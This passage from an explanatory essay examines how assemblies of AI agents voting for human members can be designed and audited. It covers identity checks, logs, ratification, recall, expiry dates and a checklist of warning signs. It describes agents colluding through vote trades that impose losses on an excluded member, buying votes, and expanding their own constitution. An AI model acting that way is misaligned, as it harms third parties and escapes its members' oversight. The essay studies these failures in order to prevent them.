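Most voting rules fail if one person can secretly control several agents. Under quadratic voting, someone who splits 100 credits equally among four accounts gets 20 votes instead of 10. Agent Village used World ID, a system for proving that a real person is behind an account without revealing who. Cosmos Institute does not report how well World ID worked.

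An identity check can't reveal whether different people's agents run on the same service or whether someone has sold control of an agent, so operators also need to ask members who runs their agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz go further in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* and consider restricting which agents people may use.

#### Logs and human responsibility

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes linking every agent to a responsible human and recording its important actions in a log that nobody can secretly alter. Agents could write rules for particular tasks, but only humans could change the basic rules, such as the minimum number of voters. That restriction would help prevent what happened in the legislature whose agents expanded their constitution to almost 10,000 words.

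Ruan and Zhang argue that if most owners are reasonable and each agent answers to its owner, the whole group will serve human interests. The three households are a counterexample. The agents of A and B do exactly what their owners want, so there is nobody to punish for C's loss. The log would help an auditor find the trade, but preventing the trade requires a different voting rule.

A detailed public log can also help vote buyers and give agents a pattern of past favours to copy. A designer could give auditors the full log immediately but delay publishing individual votes.

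#### Ratification

Ratification requires members to approve what their agents agreed to. This is especially useful when agents act without asking first, as commercial agents similar to the delegate in Zhu and colleagues' study already do. If A's agent mistakenly votes for repair c, A can stop the decision before it takes effect.

But ratification by the same majority doesn't protect an excluded member. A and B both gain from their trade, so they would approve it and C would lose the second vote too. To protect C, the assembly has to require more votes for ratification than for the original decision.

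Members also have to check what their agents say for them. On Habermolt, few people ever revised an opinion their agent had written, so an assembly that treats silence as approval may ratify nearly everything. Cosmos Institute plans to compare human-led decisions, agent-led decisions with human ratification, and a mixture of the two. Until there are results, it seems sensible to require an explicit answer when a decision could seriously harm a member, and to accept silence only for small decisions that are easy to reverse.

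#### Recall

A member who can recall an agent can replace it or take back the vote. This limits the damage a bad agent can do, but members can abuse it. Suppose B's agent votes for repair a as part of a trade, and A then recalls its agent before the vote on repair b. A gets 5 instead of 2, and B loses 3. To prevent this, the software could count both votes at the same time or require a new agent to keep any deal the other side has already fulfilled.

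#### Expiry dates

An expiry date on a deal gives excluded agents another chance to find partners. If A and B's deal lasts one year, C loses 6 once and can then try to replace A or B in the next deal. If A and B form the same coalition every year, the expiry date hasn't helped C.

A known end date can also weaken a deal that depends on trust. In the final year, neither side has to worry about losing the other's future support, so both may break their promises. If they expect this, they have less reason to cooperate the year before. This is useful when the deal harms C but a disadvantage when it benefits everyone. No trial of AI assemblies has yet tested recall or expiry dates.

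### A checklist for designers

The warning signs below tell an auditor where to look first. Most of them can also have innocent causes.

| Rule | Harm it can prevent | Main cost | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| unanimity | a majority imposing losses on others | hold-outs, and errors that block good plans | plans that benefit everyone fail by one vote |
| supermajority | trades that benefit only a small majority | a small group can block decisions | the same members are always outside the coalition |
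| random agenda setter | one agent having the proposer's advantage every time | unequal results in a single decision | agents seem to know the order in advance |
| any agent can call a vote | compromises never reaching the ballot | more chances for cycles | the assembly keeps returning to proposals it has rejected |
| secret ballots | deals that require proof of a vote | members can't easily check their agents | payments depend on the result |
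| binding deals only if all affected agents sign | a coalition locking in an outsider's loss | hold-outs | two agents always support each other without a contract |
| quadratic voting | a majority with weak preferences defeating a minority with strong ones | colluders get more votes for their credits | agents buy votes on issues their members don't care about |
| storable votes | the same harm, without the extra votes for colluders | agents may put all their votes on one issue | allied agents save votes to use against the same member |
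| independent ratings | vote trades during a round | exaggerated reports | ratings cluster at the ends of the scale |
| one agent per person | one person voting several times | members must prove their identity | several agents have nearly identical briefs |
| ratification | agents committing members to unwanted decisions | delay and effort for members | members approve long documents within seconds |
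| recall | a bad agent staying in place | uncertainty for partners in a deal | recalls come just after a partner has voted |
| expiry dates | permanent exclusion | repeated bargaining | the same coalition forms after every expiry |
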